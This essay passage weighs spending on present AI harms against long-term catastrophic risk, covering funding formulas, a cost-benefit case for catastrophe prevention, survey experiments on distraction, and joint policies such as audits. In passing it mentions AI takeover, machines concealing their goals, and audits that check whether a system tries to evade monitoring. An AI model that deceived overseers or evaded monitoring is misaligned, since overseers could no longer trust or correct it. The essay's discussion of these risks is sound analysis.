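Projects can also make each other less useful. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives an example with invented numbers. An engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either project alone would lower the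 total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

A hypothetical foundation with a budget of 100 units shows how this affects priorities. Spending *x* on present harms does 100√*x* of good, and spending *y* on long-term risk does 300√*y*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since doing twice as much good takes four times as much money.

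| Spent on present harms | Spent on long-term risk | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,828 |
| 10 | 90 | 3,162 |
| 0 | 100 | 3,000 |

Long-term work does three times as much good for the same amount of money, but the foundation should still not give it everything. The first unit spent on present harms does 100 units of good, while the hundredth unit spent on long-term risk adds only about 15. The best split is the one at which a little more money would do equally well on either side:

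50/√*x* = 150/√*y*, which means *y* = 9*x*

The foundation should therefore spend 10 on present harms and 90 on long-term risk. Dividing the money equally is worse than spending nothing on present harms, so a balanced approach in this sense can divide the money unequally.

If the second formula is changed to 100,000√*y*, the best ratio becomes a million to one, and a foundation with a total budget of $100 million should spend about $100 on present harms. It would spend practically the same amount if it believed that no amount of present harm could outweigh long-term risk, so a large enough difference in degree has practically the same effect as a difference in kind. Müller wants people to return to the normal balance of expected utility and work on problems in all time horizons, but how evenly they divide that work depends on the numbers they use. A foundation that counts 10^16 future lives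 could easily arrive at the second formula, while one that counts only living people might arrive at something closer to the first.

A difference in kind may change the budget very little. If there are so few trained researchers that long-term work can use only 60 units, a foundation with 100 units that gives this work absolute priority still has 40 left for present harms. The best split also depends on what other donors fund. If they have already spent 90 units on long-term risk and nothing on present harms, a new donor with 10 units should give all of them to present harms, even though she thinks long-term work is three times as effective.

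These formulas are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Some projects do almost no good until they reach a certain size. An inspection system for AI chips that covers only half of all data centers might catch nobody if cheaters can use the other half. When returns rise with spending in this way, it can be better to finish one project than to start two. The formulas also put wrongful accusations and the risk of extinction on a single scale, which people who believe that no amount of one can outweigh the other would reject.

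### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether to require safer cars or cleaner power plants. Shulman and Thornley argue that the same method supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't count.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years, it uses Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

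Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the US government that includes vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They calculate its value as follows:

- The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
- It lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
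- The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on saving a life is $7 million, so the reduction is worth at least $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that US agencies have to consider, a benefit of this size in ten years is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The main objection is that nobody knows whether the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that resemble ours but differ in everything we are uncertain about. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000, and they call this a low bar, but the estimate still rests on judgment. If the true reduction is 0.05 points, the benefit to living Americans falls to about $259 billion, which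 is less than the package costs.

Shulman and Thornley can answer that they chose cautious figures everywhere else. Their estimate leaves out the lives of foreigners and the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, even a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be worth about $800 billion to Americans, though not all of that would go to people alive today. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points.

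The calculation also treats the package as a single purchase, although a government can buy the parts separately. Suppose the best $100 billion of measures lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points and the other $300 billion lowers it by only 0.02. The package as a whole is worth buying, but the second part costs $300 billion and benefits living Americans by only about $103 billion, so the government should buy only the first part.

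Dividing up the package this way strengthens Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on AI. They expect AI safety and governance to account for up to $10 billion of the total cost. On their cautious figures, that money is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. A program could easily lower the risk by more than that, though nobody could observe such a small change.

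Whether future generations count may also make less difference to government policy than philosophers would expect. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy treating the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would lower existential risk only slightly more than their own proposal, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Refuges are the main exception. A bunker stocked for a few thousand people would save only a tiny fraction of people now alive, but its occupants might be able to rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them, and calculate that $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

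People who disagree about future generations could therefore agree on how a government should spend its next billion dollars. This depends on the best measures still being available, and Shulman and Thornley think they are, because the world spends so little on them. But their figure for spending on catastrophic AI risk, under $100 million a year, comes from an estimate for 2020, so arguing that the problem is neglected today requires a more recent figure.

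Shulman and Thornley's analysis also does not rank catastrophe prevention against work on present harms. A program to stop false accusations of fraud might pass the same test, in which case a government should fund both. Being wrongly called a criminal is harder to price than a medical bill, though analysts sometimes try to price moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley cite a US rule on access to buildings, for which the Justice Department considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to let wheelchair users in. This gives justice some weight in the calculation, but many people would say a wheelchair user's right to enter a courthouse should not depend on what her neighbors would pay for it.

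### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Many critics believe that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Häggström describes two possibilities. If people have a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, more attention to AI safety means less for AI ethics. But talk of extinction might also make people take all of AI's dangers more seriously, including bias and threats to privacy. For example, if a foundation's AI budget grows from $10 million to $16 million while the share for ethics falls from 50 to 40 percent, funding for ethics still rises by $1.4 million.

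*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results.

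Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have made people less concerned about immediate harms.

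| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (significant) | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (narrowly missed significance) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The earlier study is the first one for capability and the second one for likelihood and impact. The labels account for the researchers testing many hypotheses at once. Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact supports the distraction claim, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants also remained more worried about AI causing immediate harms than existential ones.

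A smaller 2023 survey of students by Friedrich is consistent with this. *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, from BlueDot Impact, describes how some students answered questions about AI safety first and others answered questions about AI bias first. According to Friedrich's own summary, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, the students who had just thought about safety were more supportive of policies against bias, while thinking about bias first had no significant effect on views about safety. The survey had only 82 respondents, so it is weak evidence on its own.

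Erich Grunewald looked at evidence other than surveys to see what happened after two open letters brought existential risk into the news in the spring of 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he found that Google search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organizations working on present harms continued to receive funding. Häggström cautions that this can't establish cause and effect. GPT-4 came out that same spring and could have increased interest in every kind of AI problem.

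Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If extinction does not hold people's attention for long, it is unlikely to draw much attention away from other problems.

### What surveys can't show about money and laws

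Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that news about existential risk does not make the public indifferent to present harms. But the distraction claim is also about foundations and lawmakers, whom the experiments did not study. A participant can report more worry about both problems at once, while a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of meetings with lobbyists and advisers.

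Swoboda and colleagues examine this wider version. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, for example, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

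These examples count against the strongest versions of the claim, but they don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Perhaps Newsom would have had more bills on present harms to sign. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased and toxic text from training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

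There is some evidence that groups worried about long-term risks have money and access to policymakers. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022, its fellowship program placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. But this does not show that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor mainly worried about extinction might have funded pandemic prevention instead.

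A better test would check whether foundations that took up existential risk reduced their grants for work on discrimination and privacy, compared with similar foundations that did not. Researchers could also count the hearings, staff hours and successful bills that legislatures devote to each kind of problem. If a legislature spent more time on catastrophic risk but no less on present harms, it must have taken the time from something else.

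### Should anyone drop the debate about superintelligence?

Ethicists also have limited time. Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, urges them to stop spending it on superintelligence and to look for new ways to reduce bias and discrimination. Ugar's main reason is that superintelligence is not feasible in the near future. This is a forecast, and it conflicts with the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

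The advice could still be right for many ethicists even if the forecast is wrong. A specialist in discrimination law might contribute a great deal to an audit of hiring software and almost nothing to research on machines that conceal their goals. She should work where her additional effort would do the most good, which can be on the smaller problem. By the same reasoning, a specialist in machine deception should keep working on superintelligence, so this argument does not support a general call to drop the subject.

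AlgorithmWatch takes a less absolute position. In its paper, Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that governments should prepare for long-term risks, but want to start from rights and accountability. They propose methods for assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights, with the affected people taking part. They also want journalists to investigate data centers, algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. In their research on regional elections in Germany, they found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation failed to recognize regional candidates.

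They object to longtermism because they think its calculations always give the same answer. In their view, near-term and long-term perspectives could inform each other, but "one framework is designed to override the other". This fairly describes what happens with the formula 100,000√*y*. It does not apply to Shulman and Thornley, who leave future generations out of their calculations and would stop funding a measure once it cost more than it was worth to people today.

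A rights-based approach still requires choosing between harms. If AlgorithmWatch can afford only one investigation, it has to choose between a welfare office that wrongly accuses 500 people and an employer whose software rejects 5,000 applicants because of their names. Both violate rights, so appealing to rights alone does not settle which to investigate. Loi and colleagues reasonably hold that large numbers do not cancel a person's rights, but they do not say how much of a budget should go to long-term risk.

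### Managing both kinds of risk

Companies often deal with minor accidents and threats to their existence at the same time. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend that people who disagree about AI borrow companies' methods, starting with a risk matrix, a chart that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. In their illustration, human extinction caused by runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact.

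They then apply two principles of risk management. The response to each risk should be proportionate to it, and the responses should fit together. A chemical company, for instance, can prevent spills this year while preparing to replace a business model that depends on burning carbon. A company can tolerate a risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Society as a whole can't transfer the risk of extinction to anyone.

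The matrix helps people who disagree about runaway AI identify whether they disagree about its likelihood or its impact. But a risk's position on the matrix does not show where to spend the next dollar. The standard assessment that Sætra and Danaher describe also includes how much better the risk could be controlled, which is closer to marginal value than likelihood or impact is.

Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse to take part. For people who think existential risk serves the interests of powerful companies, even putting it on the chart concedes too much. That is a reason to let people other than companies and safety researchers help fill in the chart, though this will not persuade everyone.

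### An alliance between AI ethics and AI safety

Häggström thinks the AI ethics and AI safety communities are natural allies because both want developers to proceed carefully. He thinks they should join forces against AI accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who fear that regulation and worries about safety will slow progress. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that leading companies' inability to control their AI systems is the same problem for people who want less racist AI now and people who do not want AI to kill them later.

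Other alliances are possible. In a 2023 public debate, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that existential risk from AI is not real, while Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it is. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because both movements grew out of the same technological utopianism, and predicts that safety researchers will join the race to build powerful AI once they think they can control it. Häggström used to find this absurd but now sees some signs of it, because the heads of the leading AI companies warn about extinction and keep building more powerful systems.

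Häggström suggests that safety researchers could ally with ethicists more easily if they talked less about trillions of future people. Saying that AI might kill everyone now alive within years is simpler and avoids giving ethicists the impression that the danger is far away. This is good advice if the danger is near, but it would not persuade someone who, like Whittaker, considers the danger imaginary.

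AI ethics and AI safety researchers already study some of the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Both fields were concerned about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but they often approached these problems differently. For example, ethics papers examined whether a person can understand and challenge a decision, while safety papers examined what happens inside the model. The safety papers have become more similar to the ethics papers over time, but the researchers warn that this may be partly because AI writing tools make all papers sound more alike.

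Few researchers collaborate across the two fields, however. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. A shared interest in interpretability is not enough to build an alliance if researchers who study unfair loan decisions never meet those who study deceptive models.

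### Policies that help with both, and one that does not

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. A religious person may oppose torture because God forbids it and an atheist because it is cruel, but both can vote for the same ban. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend this sort of agreement for AI. Sætra and Danaher say it might work for audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

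Independent audits are one policy that serves both aims. A law could require developers to give outside auditors access to a system before its release and to report serious failures afterward. The auditors could check whether the system treats similar applicants alike and whether it tries to evade monitoring. Safety researchers and civil rights groups would both benefit from this legal right of access, so they could campaign for it together without first agreeing about extinction.

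Their reasons would matter again once the law passed. If the auditors have 1,000 hours for each system, someone has to decide how to divide them between testing for discrimination and testing for dangerous capabilities. The best division depends on what the next hour of each kind of test would reveal, and people who rank the problems differently may divide the hours differently. Both groups would still be better off than with no audit.

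A limit on how many companies may build the most powerful AI would be harder to agree on. A reader discussing *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* pointed out that many analysts of existential risk have wanted few companies in the field to reduce the pressure to race, but that the resulting concentration of power would make present harms worse. Friedrich replied that other laws, such as the European Union's rules for large digital platforms, could deal with the concentration.

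That reply is only partly convincing. Suppose a government licenses only three companies. Inspectors can watch three companies more closely than thirty, and each company has fewer rivals to fear if it delays a release to run more tests. But the three can charge more, and users who suffer discrimination have few alternatives. A regulator can prevent some abuses, but it can't let in a fourth company without giving up the limit. The limit might even increase one long-term risk, since whoever gained control of the three companies could use them to entrench a dictatorship.

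Apart from that danger, the choice depends on how much safer the limit would make people. If it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, higher prices would be a poor reason to reject it. But the three companies' power over billions of users would probably do more harm than the limit prevented if the limit lowered that risk by only one in a billion.
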